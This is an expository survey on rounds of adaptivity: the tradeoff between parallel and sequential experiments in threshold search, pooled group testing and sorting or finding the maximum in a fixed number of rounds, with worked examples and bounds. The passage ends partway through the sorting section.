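# Rounds of adaptivity and the tradeoff between parallel and sequential experiments

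## What a round is, and three ways of paying for fewer rounds

The number of rounds of adaptivity is the number of times an experimenter can look at results before choosing what to try next. Running experiments one at a time lets the experimenter use all the earlier results to choose each one, while running a thousand at once gives answers sooner but means choosing all thousand before seeing any of their results. The theory of this tradeoff developed mainly in computer science. Brânzei, Paparas and Recker (2020), in *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds*, trace it to Valiant's work in the 1970s on how many comparisons parallel processors need to sort a list, and find the same problem in medical testing, optimization and the labelling of data for machine learning. The theory counts experiments and rounds separately and describes how much reducing one increases the other.

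### Terms, and a model of elapsed time

A *query* is one experiment, such as a test, a comparison, a request for a label or an evaluation of a function. The *oracle* answers queries and is the only source of information about the unknown object. Almost anything can be an oracle. *Sharp Two-Round Adaptivity and Round Hierarchies for Semantic Regular Expressions* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies text patterns that depend on judgements such as whether a phrase names a city, and the oracle there may be a language model, a database or a human annotator.

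A *round* (or batch, or stage) is a set of queries that the experimenter fixes before seeing any of their results. Its *batch width* is the number of queries in it. A *non-adaptive* strategy makes all its queries in one round, while a *fully adaptive* strategy can base each query on the results of all earlier ones. The *query complexity* of a task is the total number of queries it needs. Its *round complexity* is the number of rounds it needs when each round may hold many queries, usually up to some fixed power of the problem's size. A limit on rounds restricts only the order in which the experimenter makes queries. Huseynzade (2025) stresses in *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing, Machine-Checked in Lean 4* that the experimenter can still query any part of the input in every round.

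Authors count rounds in two ways. Huseynzade counts every batch, so one round means non-adaptive. Others leave out the first batch because there are no earlier results to adapt it to. In *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) $n^{1/2}$ queries* (2025), for example, an algorithm with r rounds of adaptivity makes r + 1 batches of queries. All the counts below include the first batch.

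Suppose every query takes time L to return its result. If the experimenter can run all of a round's queries at once, the elapsed time for r rounds is rL, however many queries they contain. Brânzei and colleagues picture a central machine that sends one query to each of many processors and waits for all the answers before sending the next set. Capacity is usually limited, though. If at most P queries can run at once, a round of width w takes L × (w/P), with w/P rounded up to a whole number. Both formulas assume that collecting the results and choosing the next batch take no time, or that L already includes that time.

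### One threshold among a million positions

Suppose a program has 1,000,000 successive versions, and a fault introduced in one of them is present in every version after it. An engineer wants to find the first faulty version. Her only experiment is to run a version and see whether the fault appears. If it does, the first faulty version is that one or an earlier one, and if it doesn't, the first faulty version is a later one.

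If she can look at results only once, she has to run every version but the last, 999,999 in all. If she skipped version 400,000, she could not tell a fault that came in there from one that came in at version 400,001. With two rounds, she can first run 999 evenly spaced versions. The results narrow the search to one stretch of 1,000 versions, and 999 more runs inside that stretch identify the version where the fault came in, for a total of 1,998 runs. In general, m tests in a round split the remaining range into m + 1 parts, so r rounds are enough once $(m+1)^r$ reaches a million. In the last two columns of the table, each test takes one day.

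| Rounds | Tests per round | Tests in all | Days, unlimited capacity | Days, 100 tests at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999,999 | 999,999 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 999 | 1,998 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 99 | 297 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 9 | 54 | 6 | 6 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Adding a second round removes 998,001 tests, which is nearly all of the saving. The third round removes another 1,701, and rounds seven through twenty together remove 34. Limited capacity changes which plan is fastest. With room for 100 tests at a time, the two-round plan takes as long as testing one version a day, and three rounds are fastest because each round's 99 tests can run at once.

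For a range of n positions, setting $(m+1)^r = n$ gives $n^{1/r} - 1$ tests per round and $r(n^{1/r} - 1)$ in all, or about $r\,n^{1/r}$. Brânzei and colleagues prove that this splitting procedure never needs more than $r\,n^{1/r}$ queries. Spacing the tests differently would not help, because an opponent who has not yet settled where the threshold is could answer each round so as to leave the largest part. After a round of $m_1$ tests at least $n/(m_1+1)$ candidates remain, after a second round of $m_2$ tests at least $n/((m_1+1)(m_2+1))$, and so on. The engineer can finish only when the product of these factors is at least n. Numbers with a fixed product have their smallest sum when they are equal, so she needs at least $r(n^{1/r} - 1)$ tests, which is the number equal splitting uses (up to rounding).

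The procedure gives an *upper bound* on the number of queries the task requires. The opponent gives a *lower bound*, which holds for every possible procedure. Both concern the *worst case*, the least favourable position of the threshold. An *average-case* bound supposes instead that the position is random. Here the average is not much lower than the worst case. Brânzei and colleagues show that a deterministic procedure that always succeeds still makes at least $\frac{r}{2e}\,n^{1/r} - r$ queries on average, where 2e is about 5.4. Theorists often drop such constants. They write O(f(n)) for a quantity that stays below some constant multiple of f(n) as n grows, Ω(f(n)) for one that stays above such a multiple, and Θ(f(n)), "of order f(n)", for one that does both. The notation shows how the number of queries grows, but someone who can run only 300 tests needs the constant too.

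When the width is fixed at p tests per round, the same arithmetic gives about $\log n / \log(p+1)$ rounds for a search among n positions, compared with $\log_2 n$ when tests are made one at a time. So p parallel tests speed up the search by a factor of only $\log_2(p+1)$. The engineer with 999 machines finishes about ten times sooner than the engineer with one, but does about a hundred times as many tests. She would need 999,999 machines to finish about twenty times sooner. Snir (1985) shows in *On Parallel Searching* that the exact bound for a sorted table of n entries is at least $\log(n+1)/\log(p+1)$ steps in the worst case, and concludes that searching has no efficient parallel solution.

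Even the logarithmic gain depends on fast coordination, because every processor in the splitting procedure has to learn after each round which stretch to search next. Snir shows that if processors cannot read the same memory cell at the same moment, the search takes at least on the order of $\log n - \log p$ steps. The $\log p$ term is then subtracted from the search time instead of dividing it, and the time spent telling the processors where to search next cancels the gain from simultaneous look-ups.

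Other searches have similar tradeoffs. Li and colleagues construct a family of text-matching problems with E relevant judgements that takes on the order of $R\,E^{1/R}$ oracle calls over R rounds. If each round is limited to B calls, the family needs on the order of $\log E / \log(B+1)$ rounds, which has the same form as Snir's result. *Optimal Search for a Maximum with Sequences of Simultaneous Function Evaluations* gives the best plan for finding the peak of a single-peaked curve, for any number of blocks of any size. The plan is the classical Fibonacci search when each block contains one experiment, and it is laid out entirely in advance when there is only one block.

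Knowing more about the object can reduce the number of experiments needed, however many rounds are allowed. If a function is known only to be continuous, the best sequential way to trap a root is to halve the interval repeatedly, which shrinks it to $(1/2)^n$ of its length after n evaluations. Gal and Miranker, in *Optimal sequential and parallel search for finding a root*, work out the best sequential and parallel plans when the experimenter also knows limits on how steep and how flat the function can be.

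### The same search with other questions

Everything so far depends on the kind of test available. Suppose the engineer could ask any yes/no question about the position of the first faulty version. She could number the versions from 0 to 999,999 in binary and ask whether each digit of the first faulty version's number is a 1. Twenty digits are enough, since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576. No question depends on the answer to another, so she can ask all twenty in one round. With eight versions, numbered 0 to 7, she would ask whether the number is in {4, 5, 6, 7}, whether it is in {2, 3, 6, 7}, and whether it is in {1, 3, 5, 7}. The answers yes, no, yes give the binary number 101, which is 5.

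Lecomte, Ódor and Thiran (2020), in *The power of adaptivity in source identification with time queries*, use this contrast to explain that binary search gains so much from adaptivity because its questions are very constrained. A batch of m free questions can have $2^m$ outcomes, but a batch of m ordered tests can have only m + 1, each a run of sound versions followed by a run of faulty ones, because most of the answers follow from their neighbours'. Adaptivity helps with ordered tests by letting the searcher place each new test where its answer is still unknown. Free questions can avoid redundant answers without adaptivity, so adaptive and non-adaptive search need the same number of questions, $\log_2 n$ rounded up. *Search Problems in Vector Spaces* (2013) shows that this equality fails again when the questions must respect a geometric structure, such as asking only about points and lines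 of a plane.

The engineer cannot ask for a binary digit, because no single run of a program reveals whether the first faulty version has an odd number. Experiments can answer only some questions directly, so a laboratory that wants fewer rounds may gain more from a new kind of assay than from more copies of the old one.

A restriction can also have the opposite effect and make extra rounds nearly useless. Suppose the positions have no order and a test shows only a hit or a miss, as when someone tries keys in a lock. For a search that must succeed, Brânzei and colleagues put the expected number of queries in r rounds at $n(r+1)/(2r)$, give or take one. For a million keys, that means about a million tests in one round, 750,000 in two and 500,000 with full adaptivity. Seeing results between rounds only lets the searcher stop early, so it never saves more than half the tests.

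The digit trick works only when there is exactly one target. Suppose instead that any number of items may be marked, perhaps none, and that the experimenter can ask whether a chosen set contains at least one of them (a pooled test, the subject of the next section). If items 1 and 2 are both marked, in binary 01 and 10, then both digit questions get a yes, and the answers give 11, which is item 3 and may well be unmarked. Gerbner and Vizer (2016), in *Rounds in a combinatorial search problem*, prove that finding one marked item in r rounds takes between $r\,n^{1/r} - 2r + 1$ and $r\,n^{1/r}$ questions, so the tradeoff follows the same curve as in ordered search, even though the experimenter may choose any set. *Finding a Hidden Edge* (2022) gives the number of questions needed as $\log_2(n+1)$ when they are adaptive and exactly n when they are non-adaptive. It also describes how a single batch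 of order $\log^2 n$ randomly chosen sets finds a marked item with high probability, so an experimenter who accepts a small risk of failure can avoid most of the extra questions that a single round would otherwise require.

| What one query asks, with a million positions | One round | Two rounds | Fully adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the target exactly here? (expected number) | about 1,000,000 | about 750,000 | about 500,000 |
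| Is the target at or before this position? | 999,999 | 1,998 | 20 |
| Is the single target in this set? | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Does this set hold any target? (any number of targets, no error allowed) | 1,000,000 | about 2,000 | 20 |

The content of an answer matters as much as the form of the question. On a path of n nodes, one exact reading of the source's distance from an end node gives its position, so no second round is needed. Lecomte and colleagues add random variation to the delays along the path. With a fixed amount of variation, finding the source takes on the order of n queries in one round but only on the order of log log n with full adaptivity, a wider gap than in the search for a threshold.

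### Three forms of the price

An experimenter who uses fewer rounds may need *more queries for the same result*. The $r\,n^{1/r}$ curve describes this tradeoff, which suits settings where running more tests is easier than waiting longer. The engineer who goes from twenty rounds to two needs 1,978 extra runs.

A laboratory with a fixed number of machines cannot do those extra runs at once, so it needs *more rounds at a fixed width*. To find the faulty version, it needs two rounds at a width of 999, three at 99 and six at 9. Cutting the machines to about a hundredth only triples the rounds, but a laboratory that already runs 99 tests a round has to grow tenfold to save one round.

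When the total number of queries is fixed, using fewer rounds gives *a worse result*. With only twenty runs, the engineer can identify the version if she does one run per round. Ten rounds of two runs leave her with 17 candidates, four rounds of five with about 770, two rounds of ten with about 8,260, and a single round of twenty with about 47,600. Brânzei and colleagues express the loss as a chance of success. If the threshold is equally likely to be at any of n positions, one round of q yes/no comparisons lets the searcher name the right position with probability (q + 1)/n, which here is 21 in a million.

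Accepting a worse result does not always reduce the number of tests proportionately. Suppose the engineer has two rounds and settles for a one-in-four chance of success. If she searches only a quarter of the range, she needs about 1,000 tests instead of 2,000, because the number of tests grows only as the square root of the range. She does better to run the full search with probability one quarter and otherwise run nothing, which averages about 500 tests and gives the same chance of success wherever the fault lies. Brânzei and colleagues prove that both figures have the right order of growth, so the advantage of the random choice is real. The advantage disappears when there is only one round, because the number of tests is then proportional to the range and searching a quarter of it already takes a quarter as many tests.

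## Group testing in two or a few stages

Group testing is a way to find a few defective items among many by testing them in pools. A pool tests positive if it contains at least one defective item and negative otherwise. Robert Dorfman proposed the method in 1943, when the United States Army was screening recruits for syphilis and nearly every blood test came back negative.

Group testing usually assumes that at most k of the n items are defective, whereas the pooled search above allowed any number of marked items. When k is small, pooling saves many tests, and two rounds, or stages, are enough to get most of that saving.

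### The counting bound

Two different sets of defectives must produce different patterns of results, or the laboratory could not tell them apart. T tests have $2^T$ possible patterns, and there are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible sets of k defectives, so a search that never errs needs

$$T \ \ge\ \log_2 \binom{n}{k} \ \approx\ k \log_2 \frac{n}{k}.$$

This counting bound holds for any number of stages. With 10,000 items and 10 defectives, there are about $2.7 \times 10^{33}$ possible sets of defectives, so the search needs at least 112 tests. The shorter formula gives 100 because it leaves out a term proportional to k.

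Allowing a small chance of error in the final answer barely lowers the bound. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2026) shows that T tests find the right set with probability at most $2^T/\binom{n}{k}$. With 101 tests, that probability is less than one in a thousand. *Adaptive Group Testing as Channel Coding with Feedback* (Aldridge, 2012) proves that one-stage and adaptive searches have the same information limit, even when tests sometimes give wrong results, so extra stages can bring a search closer to the limit but cannot lower it. The proof follows Claude Shannon's argument that feedback from the receiver does not raise the capacity of a communication channel.

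A fully adaptive search comes very close to the lower bound of $\log_2\binom{n}{k}$ tests. Hwang's splitting method divides the items into about $k$ groups and keeps halving any group that tests positive until it isolates a defective item. It needs at most $\log_2\binom{n}{k} + k$ tests, or 121 in the example, but the tester has to wait for results many times.

### Dorfman's two stages

In Dorfman's first stage, the laboratory divides the items into separate pools of m and tests each pool. In the second, it tests every item from the positive pools individually. If each item is defective with probability p, the average number of tests per item is

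$$\frac{1}{m} + 1 - (1-p)^m.$$

The first term is the item's share of the pool test, and the rest is the chance that its pool is positive. At 1% prevalence, the best pool size is 11, which gives 0.091 + 0.105, or about 0.196 tests per item, so screening 10,000 people takes about 1,960 tests. *Efficient Two-Stage Group Testing Algorithms for Genetic Screening* (Huber, 2013) gives the counting bound for items that are defective at random. At 1% prevalence, this bound is 0.081 tests per item for any number of stages.

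When the number of defectives $k$ among $n$ items is known, Aldridge and colleagues give $\sqrt{n/k}$ as the best pool size and about $2\sqrt{nk}$ as the maximum number of tests. With 10,000 items and 10 defectives, pools of 32 need at most 633 tests, over five times the counting bound.

Much of the waste comes from the first stage. At 1% prevalence, nine in ten pools of 11 are negative, so the laboratory can predict most results. Larger pools would give less predictable results, but each positive pool would require more individual tests. Putting each item into several overlapping pools avoids this problem.

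### Overlapping pools, step by step

Huber gives an example with six items and four pools: {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {2, 5, 6} and {4, 5, 6}. Only the second pool tests negative, which clears items 1, 4 and 5. The fourth pool is positive, so item 6 must be defective. The first pool is also positive, so item 2, item 3 or both must be defective. The second stage tests those two individually.

With so few items the scheme saves nothing, but the same logic works well on 10,000 items with 10 defectives:

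1. The laboratory prepares 144 pools and puts each item into 10 of them, chosen at random. Each pool then holds about 700 items and has roughly an even chance of being positive.
2. It tests all 144 pools at once and clears every item that was in at least one negative pool.
3. A sound item stays on the list only if all ten of its pools are positive, which has a chance of about $(1/2)^{10}$, or one in a thousand. About ten sound items remain, together with the ten defective ones.
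4. The second stage tests these twenty or so items individually.

The total is about 164 tests on average, a quarter of Dorfman's number, and the answer is always right.

The same reasoning explains the general cost. To reduce n items to a list of about k, each item has to be in about $\log_2(n/k)$ pools that are positive half the time. Such a pool holds about $(\ln 2)\,n/k$ items, so the number of pools is

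$$\frac{n \log_2(n/k)}{(\ln 2)\, n/k} \ =\ \frac{1}{\ln 2}\; k \log_2 \frac{n}{k},$$

or 1.44 times the counting bound. Mézard and Toninelli (2007), in *Group Testing with Random Pools*, prove that no two-stage scheme without error can do better on average when n is large and defectives are rare. They also show that this figure is attainable when k is larger than about $\sqrt{n}$. For smaller k, including 10 among 10,000, they establish only that the best multiple lies between 1.44 and 1.88. One of their optimal designs requires that no two items share more than one pool, and when defectives are very rare there are too few pools for that.

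At 1% prevalence, their lower bound is about 0.100 tests per item. Dorfman's scheme therefore uses nearly twice as many tests as the best possible two-stage scheme, which needs at least a quarter more than the counting bound.

### What certainty costs

Guaranteeing an error-free result in a single stage takes many tests. The design usually puts every non-defective item in at least one pool with no defectives, whichever k items are defective. Aldridge and colleagues report that any error-free one-stage design needs at least about $0.86(k+1)^2$ tests, unless it tests all n items individually. Known designs need on the order of $k^2 \log n$ tests.

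A construction by Kautz and Singleton shows where the square comes from. For 10,000 items, it gives each item a different polynomial of degree at most two with coefficients modulo the prime 23, which allows $23^3 = 12{,}167$ polynomials. There is a pool for each combination of one of 21 points and one of 23 values, 483 pools in all, and each item goes into the 21 pools that match its polynomial's values at those points. Two different polynomials agree at no more than two points, so ten defectives can share at most 20 of a sound item's 21 pools. At least one of its pools therefore tests negative, which shows that the item is sound. This single stage needs fewer tests than Dorfman's two, because Dorfman's pools never overlap.

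A laboratory that accepts a small risk of error can use a simpler single stage. If it doubles the random design to 288 pools, with each item in 20 of them, a sound item has about one chance in a million of appearing only in positive pools. With 10,000 items, the chance that any sound item is wrongly called defective is about 1%.

| Method, for 10,000 items and 10 defectives | Stages | Tests | Error |
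|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tests | 1 | 10,000 | none |
| Polynomial pools | 1 | 483 | none |
| Random pools | 1 | 288 | about 1% |
| Dorfman's pools of 32 | 2 | up to 633 | none |
| Random pools, then individual tests | 2 | about 164 on average | none |
| Hwang's splitting | many | up to 121 | none |
| Counting bound | any | 112 | none |

Here, adding a second stage of about twenty individual tests halves the 288 pools needed and removes the risk of error. Going from two stages to full adaptivity saves only about 43 more tests.

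If the chance of error only has to shrink towards zero as n grows, Aldridge and colleagues report that one stage reaches the counting bound when k grows no faster than about $n^{0.409}$, and needs more tests when k grows faster. Scarlett (2018), in *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing*, proves that two stages reach the bound whenever k grows as a power of n with exponent below 1. The first stage of his scheme uses about $k\log_2(n/k)$ random pools. The laboratory then looks for a set of k items that fits all the results together, rather than clearing items one by one, and the set it finds contains nearly all the defectives. The second stage tests those k items individually to remove false entries, and at the same time tests pools of all the other items to find the few defectives that the first stage missed. For large n, the second stage uses a negligible number of tests compared with the first.

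The first stage cannot be much smaller. Aldridge and colleagues explain that the standard random designs find nearly all the defectives with slightly more than $k\log_2(n/k)$ tests but almost none with slightly fewer. A laboratory that can run only 90% of those tests does better to leave a tenth of the items untested and assume they are not defective, which misses only about a tenth of the defectives.

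Group testing can reach the bound with no error in four stages. Aldridge and colleagues describe a scheme by Damaschke and Muhammad that first divides the items into many more cells than there are defectives and tests each cell. Most cells are negative, and few contain more than one defective. The second stage runs a fixed set of tests on each positive cell, which either identifies a single defective or shows that there is more than one. The third and fourth stages apply an ordinary two-stage scheme to the few cells with more than one defective, where the extra tests it needs add little to the total.

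The second of these stages needs a way to recognise a lone defective. The binary-digit questions described earlier fail when there are two defectives, but a laboratory can detect the failure by asking each question together with its opposite. A lone defective makes exactly one test in each pair positive. Two defectives differ in at least one digit, and both tests for that digit are positive. This check doubles the number of digit tests, so a scheme needs a version with fewer tests to reach the counting bound.

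| Stages | No error, average number of tests | Vanishing chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | order k² up to logarithms, or n if smaller | 1 × the bound for k up to about $n^{0.409}$, more above |
| 2 | 1.44 × for k above √n, 1.44 to 1.88 × below | 1 × |
| 4 | 1 × | 1 × |

### Average and worst case

An unlucky set of defectives can require many more tests than the average. If the ten defectives in the random design shared no pools, 100 of the 144 pools would be positive, and about 225 sound items would go on to the second stage instead of ten.

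A worst-case guarantee has to cover every possible set of defectives. D'yachkov, Vorobyev and colleagues (2016), in *On a Hypergraph Approach to Multistage Group Testing Problems*, give the best known number of tests for a two-stage guarantee with many defectives as $\frac{e}{\log_2 e}\,k \log_2 n$, or about $1.88\,k\log_2 n$. For 10 defectives among 10,000 items the formula gives about 250 tests, though it is exact only in the limit of very large n followed by large k. The constant happens to equal the upper end of Mézard and Toninelli's range, but their result is an average over random sets of defectives, while this one bounds the number of tests for the worst-case set.

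Nobody knows whether 1.88 is the best possible. Vorobyev (2019), in *A New Algorithm for Two-Stage Group Testing*, notes that the only known lower limit in this setting is the counting bound. He shows that two stages are enough to reach this bound with two defectives. His designs need about 1.04 times the bound with three defectives, 1.26 times with four and 1.46 times with six. He also proves that two stages can find more than half of the defectives with the ideal number of tests.

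A scheme that reaches the counting bound as the number of items grows very large can still need more tests than the bound at ordinary sizes. D'yachkov and colleagues' four-stage scheme for finding two defectives is optimal in the limit, but for 10,000 items it needs 33 tests, compared with a counting bound of 26.

### Wrong results and computing time

Real tests sometimes give wrong results, and Aldridge describes two common models of these errors. In the first, a pool with no defectives tests positive with some fixed probability. In the second, dilution can hide each defective independently, so a pool with several defectives is less likely to test negative than a pool with one.

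Scarlett mostly studies a symmetric model, in which every result is wrong with probability ρ. Each test then carries less than one bit of information, so the first stage needs more tests. At ρ = 0.11 a test carries half a bit, so the main term doubles from about 100 tests to about 200 for 10,000 items and 10 defectives. One test per candidate is no longer enough in the second stage, which has to test each candidate about $\ln k \,/\, \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1}{4\rho(1-\rho)}$ times, here about five, and take the majority result. This adds about 50 tests. These figures come from formulas for large n, so a real design of this size would need more.

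Scarlett also proves that symmetric noise makes at least order $k \log k$ tests necessary, however many stages there are. When $k$ is close to $n$, this exceeds the counting bound by more than any constant factor, so adaptive testing cannot achieve the ideal number of tests that it achieves without noise. If the only errors are missed defectives, Scarlett shows that the information limit can be reached, because one positive result proves that a candidate is defective and the laboratory needs to repeat tests only for the few candidates still in doubt. If the only errors are false alarms, every true defective keeps testing positive, and the laboratory has to keep testing all $k$ of them to rule out chance. He shows that the limit then cannot be reached for some values of $k$.

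Computing time is a separate obstacle. Scarlett's first stage looks for one set that fits all the results, but there are $2.7 \times 10^{33}$ possible sets, too many to check. He also gives a fast version that judges each item separately, but its first stage needs 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, times as many tests. In the noisy example, this raises the total from about 250 tests to about 340. Aldridge and colleagues report that later work removed this penalty. Without noise, a specially structured design reaches the counting bound in two stages with fast decoding. With noise, one fast method matches Scarlett's slower one in four stages, and another matches it with full adaptivity. Aldridge and colleagues still consider the exact limits for rare defectives under noise an open problem.

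Some tests also miss small amounts. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Threshold Group Testing* (2026) considers tests that are positive only when a pool holds at least t defectives, and gives the example of Covid PCR tests that needed at least 100 copies of viral RNA per millilitre. Earlier methods cited there need order $k\sqrt{t}\,\log n$ tests in one stage and order $k \log n$ in two, so adding a second stage removes the dependence on the threshold. The constants are very large, however. The two-stage bound has a factor of about 118, so for 10 defectives among 10,000 items it exceeds 10,000 tests.

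### Common defectives and unknown numbers

Pooling saves fewer tests as defectives become more common. Dorfman's scheme needs 0.43 tests per item at 5% prevalence, 0.59 at 10% and 0.91 at 25%, and above about 31% it needs more tests than testing each item individually. No other scheme can save tests at much higher prevalence. Aldridge and colleagues cite a proof that when at least 36.9% of the items are defective, even a fully adaptive, error-free search cannot use fewer tests than individual testing in the worst case.

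A second stage matters most when prevalence stays fixed while the population grows. *Small-Error Cascaded Group Testing* (McMorrow, Karamchandani and Jaggi, 2026) cites results that individual testing is then the best one-stage method, even when a small chance of error is allowed. At 1% prevalence, adding a second stage reduces the average number of tests per item from 1 to 0.196 with Dorfman's method, or possibly lower with other two-stage methods.

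Running a first stage also helps when the number of defectives is unknown. A pool gives useful information only if its size suits the number of defectives, so a one-stage design has to include pools of many sizes. Bshouty (2026) proves in *A Tight Scale-Locality Bound for Partial Detection in Non-Adaptive Group Testing* that finding any ℓ defectives in one stage takes order $\ell \log^2(n/\ell)$ tests when their total number, d, is unknown. If d is known, about $\ell \log(n/d)$ tests are enough. According to Aldridge and colleagues, order $\log n$ tests can estimate d to within a constant factor. A laboratory can therefore estimate d in the first stage and use the estimate to choose pool sizes for the second.

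### Tests that name a defective item

Making each test more informative can save more tests than adding a stage. McMorrow and colleagues study ordered pools in which the result identifies the first defective item, as when a data packet stops at the first congested link on its route. If each test puts all the items in a fresh random order, it is equally likely to identify any of the k defectives. One stage of $k \ln(k/\delta)$ tests then finds all of them with probability at least 1 − δ, regardless of the number of items. For 10 defectives and a 1% risk of error, that is 70 tests, fewer than the counting bound of 112, which applies only to tests with yes/no results.

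Extra stages still help because later tests in a single batch mostly identify defectives that earlier ones already found. After $k \ln\ln k$ tests, only about $k/\ln k$ defectives remain unseen. A second stage can leave out the known ones and find the rest with order $k$ more tests. McMorrow and colleagues prove that, for a fixed risk of error and a fixed number of stages $m$, order $k\log^{(m)} k$ tests are enough, where $\log^{(m)}$ is the logarithm applied $m$ times. The benefit of each further stage therefore shrinks very quickly.

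### Two stages in the laboratory

Laboratories often stop at two stages for practical reasons. In DNA library screening, the search for particular fragments in large collections of cloned DNA, technicians disliked even three-stage strategies, according to an account that Huber quotes. Screening often ends with a conventional retest of the relevant samples anyway, so the individual tests of a second stage can be part of that retest.

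The University of Cambridge used Dorfman's scheme to screen students for Covid-19. Aldridge and colleagues describe its pools as "social bubbles", typically of about eight students. They explain that Dorfman's method was the most widely used form of pooling in the pandemic because it was simple, worked well at prevalences between roughly 2% and 25%, and needed only two rounds of slow PCR tests. Pooling was still fairly uncommon, because rapid home tests became cheap and widely available. These tests were worse than PCR at detecting the disease, but getting results quickly and easily mattered more.

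## Sorting, selecting and finding the maximum in a fixed number of rounds

When each experiment compares two candidates and shows only which is better, doing everything in one round takes far more comparisons than choosing each comparison after seeing the earlier results. A million candidates form 499,999,500,000 pairs, and an experimenter with a single round has to compare them all, even if she wants only the best candidate. If she skipped one pair, those two might be the top two, and no other comparison would show which of them is better. With full adaptivity, she can find the best candidate in 999,999 comparisons and rank the whole million in about 20 million. With a few rounds, the number of comparisons lies between these extremes, and it falls faster with each added round for finding the best candidate than for the full ranking.

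Leslie Valiant introduced the standard model in 1975. There are n distinct items with a true order, every comparison is correct, and each round has p comparisons. The model doesn't count inference, so if A beats B and B beats C, there is no need to compare A with C. Gasarch, Golub and Kruskal note in *Constant Time Parallel Sorting* that the model also doesn't count communication between processors. Its lower bounds therefore still hold for real machines, where inference and communication take additional time.

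### The maximum

To find the maximum in two rounds, the experimenter splits the items into groups of g and compares every pair within each group. Only a group winner can be the maximum, so in the second round she compares every pair of winners. The total is about

$$\frac{ng}{2} + \frac{n^2}{2g^2}.$$

Larger groups require more comparisons in the first round but leave fewer winners for the second. The two rounds take about the same number of comparisons when $g = n^{1/3}$, and the total is then about $n^{4/3}$. With a million items, groups of 100 take 49.5 million comparisons and leave 10,000 winners, and comparing every pair of winners takes another 50 million. Groups of 125 would lower the total from 99.5 million to 94 million, but the first round would have to run 62 million comparisons at once.

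No other first round of that size leaves fewer candidates in the worst case. Gerbessiotis (2004), in *CIS 786 Homework 3 Solution Outline*, uses Valiant's argument, which treats items as points and comparisons as lines between them. By Turán's theorem, p lines among n points always leave at least $n^2/(2p+n)$ points with no line between any two of them. An opponent who chooses the results can make these items beat everything else, so any of them might still be the maximum. For 49.5 million comparisons among a million items, the formula gives 10,000, the same as the number of winners that groups of 100 leave.

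With more rounds, the experimenter puts the winners into new groups and repeats the process, as the University of Washington's *Finding The Maximum On PRAM* outlines. The new groups can be much larger, because fewer items now share the same number of comparisons. If the first groups have x items, the next can have about $x^2$, then $x^4$, and so on. Each round divides the number of candidates by the group size, and one candidate has to remain after r rounds, so

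$$x^{1+2+4+\cdots+2^{r-1}} = x^{2^r-1} = n.$$

Each round takes about nx/2 comparisons, which is of order $n^{1+1/(2^r-1)}$. The exponent is 2 for one round, 4/3 for two, 8/7 for three and 16/15 for four. Pippenger (1987), in *Sorting and Selecting in Rounds*, credits Häggkvist and Hell with proving that this is the best possible order of growth for a fixed number of rounds. Finding the maximum of a million items in three rounds takes 9.7 million comparisons, using groups of 8 in the first round, groups of 50 in the second and a single group of 2,500 in the third.

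Suppose instead that each round allows only n comparisons. A million items can be split into groups of 3, then 7, then 43, keeping the largest item in each group, which leaves 333,334, then 47,620, then 1,108 candidates for the maximum. A fourth round can compare every pair of those 1,108. A knockout tournament, which pairs off the survivors each round, would take twenty rounds. The number of rounds grows only as log log n because the group size roughly squares at every step. Valiant proved that no method with n comparisons per round can do better than that order.

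With random sampling, three rounds need even fewer comparisons. The experimenter draws 1,000 of the million items at random and compares all their pairs. She then compares the winner with every item outside the sample, and finally compares all pairs of the items that beat it. On average, about 1,000 items beat it and the three rounds take about 2.5 million comparisons in total, and the method always finds the maximum. Randomness does not help in the same way with two rounds, since Braverman, Mao and Peres (2019) prove in *Sorted Top-k in Rounds* that even a randomized method needs order $n^{4/3}$ comparisons on average.

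### A full order

Sorting in r rounds takes about $n^{1+1/r}$ comparisons, so the exponents for one to four rounds are 2, 3/2, 4/3 and 5/4. The simplest method uses *pivots*, items that the experimenter compares with all the others. To sort a million items in two rounds, she picks 1,000 pivots at random, which takes about a billion comparisons. She then knows which two neighbouring pivots each remaining item lies between, with about 1,000 items in each gap on average. In the second round she compares all pairs within each gap. Because the gaps are uneven, this takes about another billion comparisons instead of the half a billion that even gaps would require. With three rounds she can start with 100 pivots and use the two-round method inside each gap, for a total of about 370 million comparisons.

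The first round can also be fixed in advance for every input. Pippenger uses an *$a$-expanding* graph of comparisons, in which any two separate sets of more than $a$ items each have at least one compared pair between them. Choosing each pair independently with a suitable probability almost always produces such a graph, with about $n^2 \ln n / a$ comparisons.

These comparisons leave only small groups unresolved. Let m be a position in the true order, counting from the smallest item, and let v be an item well above it. We divide the items just above m into consecutive blocks of 6a items.

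1. Apart from at most a exceptions, every item like v has beaten a member of the highest block.
2. Leaving out a few badly connected items, that member has beaten at least two members of the block below, those two have beaten at least four in the next, and so on down.
3. After about $\log_2 a$ blocks, the answers show that v beats more than a items near position m. Any set of more than a items has met all but at most a of the items below it.
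4. The answers therefore show that v beats at least m items, so v cannot be in position m.

The same reasoning applies from below, so only about $a \log n$ items remain candidates for each position. The experimenter can then divide the list into overlapping groups of about that size and sort each group separately.

To sort in r rounds, she chooses a so that the groups have about $n^{1-1/r}$ items. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the first round then takes $n^{1+1/r}$ comparisons. Sorting one group in the remaining r − 1 rounds takes about n comparisons, and there are about $n^{1/r}$ groups, so sorting them all also takes about $n^{1+1/r}$. Selecting the median takes fewer comparisons, because she needs to keep only one group of candidates after the first round. Pippenger shows that selecting the median, or any other position, takes the same power of n as finding the maximum, with extra logarithmic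 factors.

Gasarch and colleagues simulated these methods on lists of up to 16,384 items. Pippenger's coin probabilities gave the first round more comparisons than the second, and the simulations worked best with 0.36 times as many first-round comparisons. Researchers took longer to find designs that don't use chance. According to Gasarch and colleagues, one early two-round design compared 13/15 of all pairs and a later one compared 4/5. Brânzei and colleagues report that Wigderson and Zuckerman eventually reduced the number of comparisons to $n^{1+1/r+o(1)}$, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows.

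### How close the bounds are

Bollobás (1988), in *Sorting in rounds*, proves that for large n the number of comparisons in each round need not exceed

$$2^{r+1}\, n^{1+1/r}\, \frac{(\log n)^{2-2/r}}{(\log\log n)^{1-1/r}}.$$

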